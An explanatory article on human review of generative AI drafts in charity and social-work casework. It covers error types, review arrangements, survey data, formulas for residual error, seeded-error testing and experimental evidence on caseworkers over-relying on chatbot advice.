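# Human review of generative AI output in high-stakes communications and casework

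## Where a person checks AI drafts, and what can be wrong with them

Human review of generative AI output means that a person checks what an AI system has produced, and can change or reject it, before anyone sends, files or acts on it. Charities, councils and health services rely on such review for a growing share of their written work, including letters to clients, answers to advisers' questions, and notes of meetings and visits. Much of this writing is part of casework, the ongoing work on one person's situation in areas such as debt advice, benefits claims, housing, asylum or safeguarding (protecting children and adults at risk from abuse and neglect). An output is high-stakes when an error in it could cause someone to lose money, safety, liberty, legal rights or support they need.

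### How a language model drafts a letter

When an adviser pastes notes from a phone call into a chatbot and asks for a letter to the client, the software splits the request and the notes into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model, a program trained on a very large body of text, then computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the letter ends.

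The notes matter because the probability of each next word depends on them. If they contain "£45 a month", the number 45 becomes far more probable after the words "you can afford £". But predicting the next word does not include checking the finished sentence against the notes. When the notes lack detail, the most probable continuation is whatever letters of this type usually contain. Advice letters usually record what the client agreed to do, so the draft may record an agreement that nobody made.

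Vousden explains in *Can charities use AI responsibly?* that the models predict realistic-sounding content, not truth. The result is usually called hallucination, which is content that a model states as fact although its source material does not support it. The opposite fault is omission, where the output lacks a fact, warning or step it should contain. Neither fault shows in the prose. The same process writes true and false sentences, so the false ones are just as fluent. Some tools link to the passages they drew on, which makes checking faster, but somebody still has to open the passages and read them.

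The software also picks each token partly by chance, so the same request made twice can produce two different letters. One good draft is therefore weak evidence that the next will be good. Vousden advises charities to have people review all outputs before using them.

### Four pieces of casework

A letter confirming debt advice goes to the client after a call or an appointment. The client may act on it weeks later, when it is their only record of the conversation, and a wrong deadline can lead to them losing their home. When an adviser asks a tool whether a client qualifies for a benefit, a wrong "no" is often more dangerous than a wrong "yes", because a client who never claims never gets the official decision that might have exposed the mistake. A safeguarding note is used for longer and read by more people, and other professionals will base their plans on what it includes or omits about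 self-harm. When the draft is an email or webchat reply to someone in distress, the reviewer may have two minutes and almost no file to check it against. The tone may be wrong, or the reply may leave out the number of a crisis line.

In a speech in September 2026, Andrew Harper, deputy chief executive of the investment manager Epworth, said charities should leave certain decisions to "a named human being who can be asked why", according to Civil Society's *An AI policy ‘nobody has read is not governance’, charities warned* (2026). He included any decision that turns a person away, involves a child or an adult at risk, or might reasonably lead to an appeal. None of the four documents above is itself a decision, but the difference is small in practice, because an adviser who relies on a tool's answer and tells a client that there is no point in claiming has turned that client away.

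### Who checks, and when

"Human in the loop" can mean any of four arrangements, which protect the client to very different degrees.

Users often check their own AI drafts. For example, an AI scribe records and transcribes a social worker's conversation and drafts a summary or case note, which the same social worker then corrects. The social worker has an advantage over any other reviewer because they were present for the conversation. Bridgespan (2026), a nonprofit consultancy, has its employees treat every output as a draft that needs revision and assume that generated data are incorrect.

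Social workers differ in how thoroughly they check AI drafts. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied AI scribes in social work through 39 interviews across 17 councils. According to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), which advises on social care law, the tools require workers to sign off the output before it can move forward, but some spend an hour checking it while others skim for a few minutes and paste the text into the case system. The social workers assumed full responsibility for the tools, but their views on the tools' reliability and on the "human in the loop" varied widely, according to the extract in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*. People checking their own drafts are also open to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output instead of looking for and weighing evidence themselves.

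An organisation can instead require a second person, usually a supervisor, to approve each draft. The supervisor brings experience and some distance from the text, but did not hear the conversation behind it. Whether this arrangement is stronger than self-checking depends heavily on whether the supervisor receives only the letter or also the notes or recording it was based on.

Checking a sample afterwards takes much less work. For example, a manager pulls 20 of last month's 400 letters and reads them closely. If four of the 400 contain a serious error, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 19%. The check also comes too late for the clients, since the letters have already been sent. It is useful for what the manager can learn about the tool and the staff.

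Finally, a person may monitor a system that acts by itself, reading logs or alerts and stepping in when something looks wrong. The monitor may see a message only after the client does. *Artificial Intelligence and Australian Charities* (Weinert and Wang, 2026) describes chatbots that already handle routine enquiries this way in some charities, and the AI agents of 2026 can send email unprompted.

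Only self-checking and approval by a colleague can stop every faulty letter before it goes out, so only they count as human review in the strict sense. Even with these checks, responsibility can be unclear. Social Work England's *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work*, which summarises two pieces of research from spring 2025, notes that it was not always clear whether the social worker, the line manager or the software maker was responsible for an AI output.

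### How many charities use AI, and how many have rules for it

Several recent surveys have measured AI use in charities. The largest British one is the annual Charity Digital Skills Report, which surveyed 807 charity representatives in 2026, 71% of them from charities with incomes up to £1m. Civil Society's *Trust issues rise as charities’ AI adoption continues* (2026) and the accountancy body ICAEW (2026) give its main figures. The organisation Charity Digital published a newer and much smaller survey, with 118 respondents, on 20 November 2026. Lake (2026) reports the results in *84% of charities use AI but only 23% use it strategically*. Charity Times' *Nine in ten charities using AI but few exploring its ‘true potential’* describes a survey by the software vendor Blackbaud of 380 charity representatives, most of them from the UK's largest charities.

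Two more surveys extend beyond Britain. NTEN, a nonprofit technology network, and Bridgespan surveyed 917 nonprofit staff and executives in summer 2026, and Nonprofit Brief's *Nonprofit AI Use Is Outrunning Nonprofit AI Rules* (2026) reports the results. Infoxchange surveyed 824 organisations in Australia and New Zealand in 2025. The Institute of Community Directors Australia's *AI is growing and has huge potential* (2025) reports that survey's figure on AI use, and IT Brief New Zealand's *AI use in not-for-profits surges but digital gaps remain stark* (2025) reports its figure on policies.

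| Survey | Use of AI | Policy or written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Charity Digital Skills Report, 2026 (UK) | 79% of charities, up from 76% | 51% lack a formal policy; 36% of small charities have one |
| Charity Digital, November 2026 (UK) | 84% of respondents; 60% use generative tools | 34% have a policy; 39% are creating one |
| Blackbaud, 2026 (UK) | 91% of charities | 30%, up from 16% in 2025 |
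| NTEN and Bridgespan, 2026 | About 74% of respondents, at least weekly | 39% of executives report written guidance |
| Infoxchange, 2025 (Australia and New Zealand) | 67% use generative AI | 14% |

The figures on AI use are fairly consistent, but those on AI policies vary. Charity size cannot fully explain the variation, because Blackbaud's respondents came mostly from the largest British charities and still reported fewer policies than the other two UK samples. Differences in wording probably account for some of the gap. Self-selection may also contribute, since people who answer a survey about digital skills are unlikely to be a random sample of the sector. It seems safe to say that most British charities now use AI, and that roughly 30% to 50% of those answering such surveys have a policy on it.

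A charity can have an AI policy without having a review procedure. Zoe Amar, who co-wrote the Skills Report, told Ballam (2026), in *The Charity Digital Skills Report 2026*, that one can spot the policies charities wrote in a panic after ChatGPT appeared, and that governance has to catch up with agents and with AI built into existing software. There are fewer figures on review itself. Candid, a US organisation that gathers data on nonprofits, reports that 42% of nonprofits require human review of AI outputs, while 61% of donors consider it important.

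British charities seem to have made the most progress with human review in fundraising. Charity Excellence's *AI Future Charity Report Part 1* (2026), based on thousands of self-assessments, rates human review of AI-generated funding bids among the sector's most mature controls, while all three board-level controls on AI got the lowest rating. A bad bid can lose a charity its grant, but it seldom puts a client's home or safety at risk the way a bad advice letter does.

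It is hard to say how much of the AI use is casework. In the Skills Report, 60% of charities use AI for everyday tasks like emails and meeting notes and only 9% use it to deliver services, according to McMinn (2026) in *What the Charity Digital Skills Report 2026 tells us about the future*. The 9% does not capture the full risk to clients, because the person typing a letter confirming debt advice sees it as an everyday email. Social work provides more direct evidence, though the sample is small and now old. Of 155 social workers who answered the regulator's survey in spring 2025, 40% had used AI at their employer's direction and 24% had used generative AI without that direction, Social Work England reports. Charities are often unsure how their AI use affects clients. In the November 2026 survey, Lake notes, 42% of respondents knew of AI's risks but not how these applied to the people they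 serve, and a fifth had never considered the risks.

### What a reviewer needs in order to see an error

For anyone organising a check, it is more useful to sort errors by what the reviewer needs in order to notice them than by what went wrong in the draft, which is what words like "hallucination" describe. Reviewers can spot some errors from the draft alone. They can find others only by comparing the draft with its source, meaning the notes, recording or document the tool worked from. Recognising others takes expert knowledge of the rules, and a few errors show up only when someone compares many cases.

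A short fictional letter contains all of them. An adviser at a debt charity in England has spoken to a client, Siobhan Keogh, and typed these notes: "Call 3 March. Hours cut in November, has lost track of bills since. Owes £5,040 (council tax £1,840, credit card £3,200). Breathing space explained: 60 days, payments paused. Must send payslips by 14 March before we can apply." Breathing space is a legal scheme in England and Wales that holds off most creditors while a person gets debt advice. From the notes and the transcript of the call, the AI tool drafts this:

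> Dear Ms Key O,
>
> Thank you for speaking to me on 3 March. You have been finding it hard to keep on top of your money, and you now owe £5,040.
>
> We talked about breathing space. It lasts for 60 days, and during that time you can pause your payments, including your rent. You also agreed to offer your credit card company £60 a month.
>
> Please call me if anything changes.

The easiest errors to find are those a reader can see in the draft alone, such as garbled names, contradictory dates and half-finished sentences. "Ms Key O", for example, is a garbled name of the sort that speech recognition produces from an Irish surname. Any attentive reader will notice it, even without notes or training in debt advice. Global Government Forum's *Scribe and prejudice?* mentions that social workers have found "gibberish" around names in real records.

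**The source.** Nobody on the call agreed to offer £60 a month, and the notes contain no such figure. The letter also leaves out the payslips, so Ms Keogh will not know that the charity is waiting for them, 14 March will pass, and the application will stall. The reviewer can find both faults by comparing the letter with the notes, but the omission is harder to spot. The invented £60 is on the page to question, and the adviser may remember that the subject never came up. To find the missing payslips, the reviewer has to go through the notes line by line, checking whether each item is in the letter.

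The stakes can be far higher than £60. Social Work Today quotes a social worker in the Ada Lovelace study who found that a tool's summary reported suicidal ideation, although the client had never mentioned it. The entry was presumably well written, so a manager who saw only the summary would have had no reason to doubt it and might have acted on it. When a scribe has drafted both the notes and the letter, an error in the notes can pass into the letter. The two will then agree, so the reviewer has to check the letter against the recording or their own memory.

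**Expert knowledge.** The line about rent matches the notes, which say "payments paused", but it is wrong. Breathing space covers debts that a person already has. Rent and household bills that fall due during the 60 days normally remain payable, and an adviser may have to end the protection if the client stops paying them. If Ms Keogh followed the letter, she could end up with new rent arrears. An experienced debt adviser would see the error at once, probably without opening the notes, but a new volunteer might check every figure, find them all correct and send the letter.

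**Many cases together.** "You have been finding it hard to keep on top of your money" is a fair enough rendering of "has lost track of bills", and the notes also support "your hours were cut in November". A reviewer who sees one letter has little reason to object to either sentence. But suppose someone reads 200 of the charity's letters and finds that those to women mostly dwell on how the client copes, while those to men mostly begin with the lost job or reduced hours. That pattern is biased emphasis, which even a careful check of a single draft would miss. In a similar pattern in real summaries of care records, LSE researchers found that words such as "disabled" and "complex" appeared significantly more often in descriptions of men.

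Which faults are caught in Ms Keogh's letter depends on who checks it and what they can see. Her own adviser, if not too rushed, could probably remove the £60 and correct the rent, and might remember the payslips. A supervisor who receives only the letter can correct the name and remove the line about rent, but could not know that the £60 was invented or that a deadline was missing, and would have no reason to query the sentence about keeping on top of money. The supervisor would approve the letter, and it would go out with three of its five faults uncorrected.

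## How to measure whether review works

Review is worth having if it reduces the harm from faulty letters, and that depends on three rates. Error prevalence, p, is the share of AI drafts that contain an error. The detection rate, d, is the share of faulty drafts that the reviewer finds and corrects. The spoiling rate, f, is the share of correct drafts that the reviewer makes wrong, for example by changing a correct deadline or adding an outdated rule.

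Discussions of human review often leave out the errors that reviewers themselves introduce. In *Human review*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, asks organisations for documented controls against such errors.

### Counting the errors that remain

Suppose a tool drafts N letters. Np of them are faulty, and the reviewer misses a share 1 − d of these, which leaves Np(1 − d). The other N(1 − p) drafts were correct, and the reviewer spoils N(1 − p)f of them. The residual error, meaning all the faulty letters that exist after review, is the sum of the two:

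Residual error = N[p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f]

In a batch of 1,000 letters with p = 5%, d = 60% and f = 1%, 50 drafts are faulty. The reviewer corrects 30 of these and misses 20, but also spoils 1% of the 950 correct drafts, or 9.5 on average. So 29.5 faulty letters go out, compared with 50 without review. This is a reduction of 41%, which is noticeably less than the 60% detection rate.

Now suppose the charity buys a better tool and p, the share of drafts that are faulty, falls to 1%. Reviewers tend to find a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, so let d, the share they find, fall to 40%. Of 1,000 drafts, 10 are faulty. The reviewer misses six of these and introduces errors into 9.9 of the 990 correct ones. That leaves 15.9 faulty letters, compared with 10 without review.

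Review reduces the number of faulty letters only when pd is greater than (1 − p)f, where p is the share of drafts that are faulty, d is the share of faulty drafts that reviewers fix, and f is the share of correct drafts that they spoil. If d is 40% and f is 1%, p has to be above about 2.4%. These rates are illustrative, and f in particular is a guess. But f matters more as the tools improve, because there are more correct drafts to spoil and fewer faulty ones to fix.

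### Weighting errors by severity

The formula counts a misspelled street name and a missed court deadline as one error each. Weighting errors by the harm they do can change the conclusion about whether to keep review. In the example with p = 1%, the reviewer fixes four of the AI's errors and adds 9.9 new ones. Suppose the AI's errors are mostly wrong deadlines, with a weight of 20, and the reviewer's are mostly typos, with a weight of 1. The harm without review is 10 × 20 = 200. With review it is 6 × 20 + 9.9 × 1 = 129.9, so the charity should keep the review even though more letters now contain a mistake. At these rates, review reduces total harm whenever the average AI error is more than about two and a half times as harmful as the average reviewer error.

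Review can also increase harm while reducing the number of errors. In the example with p = 5%, suppose the AI's errors are trivial, with a weight of 1, while the reviewer's are misstatements of benefit rules, with a weight of 5. Harm rises from 50 without review to 67.5 with it, of which 20 comes from the AI's remaining errors and 47.5 from the reviewer's.

American food benefits (SNAP) have an official measure of this kind. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) explains that the federal government measures each state's errors as the dollars overpaid or underpaid, as a percentage of all benefits issued, and disregards discrepancies below a threshold ($56 in the 2024 fiscal year). Errors measured in dollars are easy to weight. The harm from a letter that omits a crisis line has no dollar amount, so a charity has to choose its weights by judgement, preferably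 before anyone sees the results.

### What a second reviewer adds

In the example with 50 faulty drafts, the first reviewer misses 20. If a second reviewer also finds 60% of errors, and their misses are independent of the first reviewer's, they will find 12 of the 20 and leave eight. But a careful reviewer has already missed these 20, so a colleague with the same training and the same papers will probably find many of them hard to spot too. If the second reviewer finds only a fifth of them, 16 remain.

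A second reviewer with f = 1% will also spoil about 9.7 of the 970.5 letters that are correct after the first review. If this reviewer finds a fifth of all the errors then present, including those the first reviewer introduced, they correct 5.9 of the 29.5 faulty letters and add 9.7. That leaves 33.3 faulty letters, more than before the second check. An independent second reviewer who finds 60% of the errors would reduce the total to about 21.5.

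A randomised trial in medical research found that adding a second reviewer reduced missed items but increased false alarms. Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020), in *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, had 280 people sort 2,000 abstracts into relevant and irrelevant. Single reviewers missed 13% of the relevant studies and pairs missed 3%, close to the 2% expected if the two reviewers' errors were fully independent. But single reviewers correctly rejected 79% of the irrelevant abstracts, while pairs rejected only 69%. Wrongly keeping an abstract adds a few minutes of reading for a researcher, but a needless change to a correct advice letter may mislead the client.

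These reviewers were volunteers working separately online, so their misses were probably more independent than those of an adviser and a supervisor in the same office. Giving the adviser and supervisor different tasks should make their misses more independent. One could compare the letter with the notes line by line while the other checks the statements about the rules.

Some errors get past any number of similar checks. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. The study tested only AI reviewers and did not count false alarms, which also add up when reviewers' findings are combined. Still,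 omissions are hard for people to catch too, as the missing payslips in Ms Keogh's letter illustrated.

### Why approval rates, edits and time saved mislead

In most organisations, the review software already logs how many drafts reviewers approved, how many they edited, and how long the work took, but none of these figures measures the share of errors that reviewers caught.

An approval rate does not show how many faulty letters go out. Suppose reviewers edit 40 of 1,000 drafts and approve the other 960 unchanged, an approval rate of 96%. If 50 drafts were faulty, and the reviewers corrected 30 of them but introduced errors into 10 good ones, 30 faulty letters went out. If 200 were faulty, and the reviewers corrected 32 but introduced errors into eight good ones, 176 went out. The 80% approval figure for Caddy, an AI assistant for Citizens Advice advisers, has the same limitation.

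Another problem with edit rates is that many edits change only the tone. The ICO recommends logging overrides and the reasons for them. Such a log would distinguish a corrected deadline from a friendlier opening, but it would not include errors that reviewers missed.

Time saved is a poor measure of review because a reviewer can increase it by checking less. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who use AI for a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One compares the draft with the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and sends it out after six minutes with both errors still in it, saving 28 minutes more than the first.

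Lijo also tested a version of this on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafting model made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the reviewer was told the true error rate. A measure of time saved would have made the reviewer look better when it was less careful. The test is weak evidence about people because it used one model with explicit costs in its instructions.

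Time saved is a useful measure when combined with a count of errors. Lijo divides the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task to get a break-even figure, the time spent correcting each error at which the tool saves nothing. If a tool saves 18 minutes a letter and lets through three more faulty letters per hundred, it saves time overall only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to put right. Ten hours may be plenty to correct a wrong figure in an internal report, but it will not be enough to put right an error that leads to an eviction.

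### Seeded errors

Without measurements, anyone planning a review has to guess how often reviewers will correct errors. Chohlas-Wood simulated checks on food-benefit cases before payment, and assumed that a reviewer has a 50% chance of correcting the errors in one part of a case when searching it unaided, and an 80% chance when checking a specific discrepancy that an AI has flagged. Under the main assumptions, reviewing the riskiest cases without AI flags costs about seven times as much as reviewing them with flags. Combining the two kept its advantage across a wide range of assumptions, but a state would still need to test its own reviewers to know how often they correct errors.

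The most direct test is to place a known mistake, called a seeded error, in the reviewer's queue. A colleague outside the review team checks a draft against the notes, changes one thing and records the change. In Ms Keogh's letter, they might restore the payslip deadline but move it from 14 to 24 March. The reviewer handles the draft like any other. Whether or not the reviewer finds the mistake, the colleague then withdraws the draft and sends the correct version. The share of seeded errors that reviewers correct is an estimate of d.

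Experts can do poorly on such tests. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 peer reviewers at the medical journal BMJ three papers, each containing nine planted major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 in the first paper, a detection rate of 29%. These were flaws in research methods, which may be harder to see than a wrong date, so a charity should not use the figure as an estimate for caseworkers. But the result does show why it should not assume a high d just because its reviewers are experienced.

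*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used planted errors to test people checking AI output. Twelve people with teaching experience saw an AI system's scores for teaching videos, some of which the researchers had changed by at least two points on a five-point scale. The participants knew that the AI could be wrong but not that the researchers had planted errors. Given one planted error and one sound score, someone using the participants' ratings to pick out the error would be right about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

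Two details of the method are worth copying. The researchers included sound scores as well as planted errors, because otherwise a reviewer who objected to everything would get full marks. They also measured separately whether people noticed a bad score and whether it still moved their own score in the wrong direction. Both measures are needed because noticing a wrong figure doesn't protect the client if the reviewer approves the letter anyway. Planting errors also takes care, and the researchers had to discard eight of their 34 as invalid.

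How many seeds does a small charity need? If its reviewers find 60% of them, the uncertainty looks like this:

| Seeds | Found | 95% interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% |
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 200 | 120 | 53% to 67% |

A usable estimate of a whole team's detection rate probably requires at least about 50 seeds (deliberately planted errors). A charity that sends 400 letters a month and plants eight seeds a month in them would reach that number in about six months. Twenty seeds are enough to reveal very poor detection, since a team that finds only four of 20 almost certainly has a true detection rate below 50%. If the charity wants a separate estimate for omissions, it needs another 50 seeds of that type.

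Judging an individual reviewer takes many tests. Airports have long tested screeners with software that projects images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed about 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at one European airport. Scores reached a reliability of 0.7 after about 100 tests per screener, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. This held only when screeners missed more than a tenth of the images on average, because very easy tests give everyone nearly the same score.

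Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person tested. By their formula, that would take about 170 tests per person. The number for advice letters could differ, but a charity with six reviewers sharing eight seeds a month would need more than six years to give each reviewer even 100. It should use seeds to judge its review procedure, not individual staff.

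The airport study also gives some reason to think that reviewers who catch more seeded errors will catch more real ones. Screeners who scored better on the projected images were also better at catching testers who tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This link would need to be checked for advice letters. Seeded errors are useful only if they resemble the tool's real mistakes, and people who invent errors tend to think of wrong numbers more readily than missing warnings, so it is safer to copy errors from past drafts.

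Seeds can also change the behaviour they measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search for a T that rarely appeared among Ls. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in extra known targets, followed by feedback. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each appeared among the extra ones. If checking a charity's letters works similarly, seeding only wrong figures will make reviewers better at spotting wrong figures, and the charity will then overestimate how well they spot other errors.

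### Re-checking a sample against the source

A blind re-review uses real errors instead of invented ones. The charity keeps both the AI draft and the approved letter for every case and picks a random sample of cases. An experienced adviser then compares both versions with the notes or recording, without knowing which is which or who did the review. This is the only method in common use that yields p, the share of drafts that are faulty, d, the share of faulty drafts whose approved version is correct, and f, the share of correct drafts whose approved version is faulty. The ICO advises organisations to write down the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerance, which makes a bad result harder to explain away later.

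Re-review is limited by the small number of errors in a sample. If p is 5%, 200 cases will contain only about ten faulty drafts. If reviewers corrected six of the ten, that result is compatible with a detection rate anywhere from 31% to 83%. Fifty seeded errors give a better estimate of d than 200 re-checked letters, but the re-checked letters give better estimates of p and the total residual error.

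Even if an audit of 100 letters finds no faults, the true rate of faulty letters could still be as high as 3%. By the rule that Lijo uses, showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below q takes about 3/q clean audits in a row, so showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 letters. A small charity with serious errors in one letter in 500 may never be able to show that its rate is that low.

The person re-checking can also miss things, and some errors leave no trace in the file. Auditors of American food benefits therefore re-read the papers, interview the household again and collect new information. Chohlas-Wood points out that comparing documents can reveal a wage copied wrongly from a payslip, but not a job the applicant never mentioned. A charity could do something similar cheaply by phoning ten clients a month and asking what they understood they had to do, and by when.

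### Comparison with unaided work

To judge whether a 3% fault rate in its reviewed letters is good, a charity needs to know how often advisers make mistakes in letters they write themselves. Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit*, which draws on the rollout of a generative AI tool across the UK government, advises organisations to regularly compare AI-assisted decisions with human-only ones. For a fair comparison, a charity would assign cases to the two methods at random, because advisers who choose may give the AI the easy cases and make it look better than it is. One person would then re-check letters from both methods without knowing which method produced each one.

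Most small charities would not have enough letters for this trial. A charity would need about 1,500 letters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between fault rates of 3% and 5%. Charities that use the same tool could pool their cases, though differences in their clients and procedures would make the result harder to interpret. A smaller trial could still detect a very large difference.

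### What experiments on people and AI have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, and 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

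The combination beat both people and the AI when people alone were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people (g = −0.54). In one experiment, the AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. With bird photographs, the AI's accuracy was again 73%, but people reached 81% alone and 90% with the AI. These results fit the residual-error formula. When the AI is rarely wrong and reviewers are not very good at spotting its errors, the correct answers they overturn can outnumber the errors they fix.

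That meta-analysis is now mostly of historical interest, because it covers largely older, non-generative systems. Its successor, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, and uses AI agents to find and read the studies. Again, people with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but underperformed whichever was better alone, people or AI (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allow the second comparison. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, but the studies differed in so many other ways that this division of work may not be the cause. The averages also combine speed, accuracy and creative quality, so a debt charity cannot use them to estimate how often reviewers catch errors.

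Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because most participants had no chance to learn. Only ten of the 74 papers had conditions in which people found out the right answer after each case. When participants received AI explanations but no feedback, humans and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.3), though the estimate is uncertain and could be zero. No study varied the feedback experimentally, so the argument remains a plausible guess. If it is right, many caseworkers are in the condition that did worse, since they seldom learn which of the letters they approved were wrong. Telling them which seeded errors they missed would be an easy remedy to try.

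Another possibility is to give people only some of the cases. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants judged whether statements were true after seeing an AI's estimate of the probability. When the AI was confident, participants would have done better to follow it, but they trusted their own judgement too much. The most accurate arrangement let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and left the uncertain ones to people. The experiment used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The researchers estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best mixture of people and AI would be barely more accurate than the AI alone.

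This seriously challenges the habit of having a person review everything, at least for tasks with one right answer and a reliable probability that the output is correct. An advice letter contains dozens of statements rather than one answer, and they don't come with reliable probabilities. Nothing in Ms Keogh's letter indicated that the £60 was less certain than the date of the call. A charity that wanted to send some letters unchecked would first need a score that reliably identifies the safe ones, and would have to test it by checking letters from the "safe" group against their notes.

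## When caseworkers correct AI mistakes and when they adopt them

A person who checks AI output can accept output that is wrong (over-reliance) or reject output that is right (under-reliance). An average accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these mistakes, because both lower it. An experiment with benefits caseworkers in Los Angeles measured them separately and found a great deal of both. It is probably the best evidence so far on what happens when an adviser asks a chatbot about a client's entitlement.

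### A chatbot with a known error rate

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofits that help people claim benefits. They had about four years' experience on average. Unlike the officials who decide claims, they may have to cover a dozen or more programmes, so few can become expert in any one. Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food benefits in California.

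To get hard questions, the researchers started from federal records of the mistakes that benefit agencies often make, had GPT-4 draft questions about them, and had two experienced auditors confirm each answer. One question is whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The answer is yes for a client over 60 and no for a younger one without a disability, so the caseworker has to know the rule and read the client's details.

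A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each one. These were real outputs from GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, but the researchers had collected them in advance, which let them control how many were wrong. The number of correct suggestions each caseworker saw ranged from 24 of 45 (53%) to all 45. The researchers asked everyone not to look anything up.

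| Accuracy of the chatbot | Caseworkers | Their average score |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53% to 73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80% to 93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96% to 100% | 51 | 76% |

Caseworkers would have scored 20% to 25% by guessing. Suggestions from the best chatbots raised their unaided score by 27 percentage points, and even the worst raised it by eight. Caseworkers took about the same time either way, a median of 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without.

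### What wrong suggestions did

These averages hide how badly a single wrong suggestion could mislead a caseworker. To measure that, Gosciak and colleagues took only the 35 questions that at least some caseworkers had seen with a wrong suggestion, and compared answers to them under all three conditions.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |
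| 4 easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| 11 medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| 20 hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

A wrong suggestion halved the share of correct answers. Accuracy fell by 45 points on easy questions, 32 on medium questions and nine on hard ones. The drop was smallest on hard questions partly because most caseworkers already got them wrong, so there were few correct answers to lose.

Caseworkers were no better at resisting the chatbot's bad advice on easy questions than on medium ones. Accuracy fell by about 60% relative to the unaided score on both. Many caseworkers who would have answered correctly on their own evidently accepted a wrong answer instead. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that they lacked the confidence to overrule the chatbot.

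Caseworkers also did poorly on the four questions whose answers depended on the client's circumstances, such as age or self-employment. They got about a third right unaided and only 7% right after a wrong suggestion. Four questions are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result matters because applying general rules to particular clients is one of the main things advisers are supposed to do.

After the test, caseworkers estimated how many of the suggestions had been correct. Their estimates averaged 76% and had almost no correlation with the true figure (0.04). They could not tell whether their chatbot had been flawless or wrong nearly half the time. Those with a flawless chatbot did not follow its suggestions significantly more often than those with the error-prone one. How often someone had accepted earlier suggestions was a better predictor of whether they would accept the next. Years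 of experience and familiarity with chatbots made little difference to scores.

The caseworkers got no feedback on their answers, as is usual in casework, and learned almost nothing about the chatbot's accuracy after seeing 45 suggestions in a row. This is a serious problem for any charity that relies on its advisers to notice when a tool is unreliable.

### When advice breaks even

The same figures show how accurate a chatbot has to be before it helps more than it harms. Let a be the share of suggestions that are correct. Let u be the caseworkers' accuracy when unaided, c their accuracy after a correct suggestion, and w their accuracy after a wrong one. With the chatbot, their average accuracy is ac + (1 − a)w. This equals their unaided accuracy when

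a = (u − w) / (c − w)

For all 35 questions, the break-even point is (38 − 18.5) / (72.9 − 18.5), or about 36%. A chatbot that was wrong more often than right could still have improved the caseworkers' answers, because they did so badly without it. The break-even point is 17% for hard questions, 56% for medium questions and 81% for easy ones. The calculation assumes that people respond to suggestions the same way however accurate the chatbot is, which fits the finding that they agreed with good and bad chatbots about equally often.

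Nava, an American company that develops software for public services, built a real chatbot for these caseworkers. It got 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions right, but only 76% when the researchers rewrote them without answer options. With a chatbot that is 85% accurate, caseworkers' accuracy would rise from 75% to 77% on the easy questions and from 22% to about 60% on the hard ones. With one that is 76% accurate, their accuracy on the easy questions would fall from 75% to 72%.

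These figures use one accuracy rate for every level of difficulty, whereas a real chatbot will probably do better on easy questions. A charity would need to know how accurate its tool is on each kind of question, and how accurate its advisers are without it. A tool that is 85% accurate overall could greatly help a volunteer asked about an unfamiliar benefit but be almost useless to a specialist.

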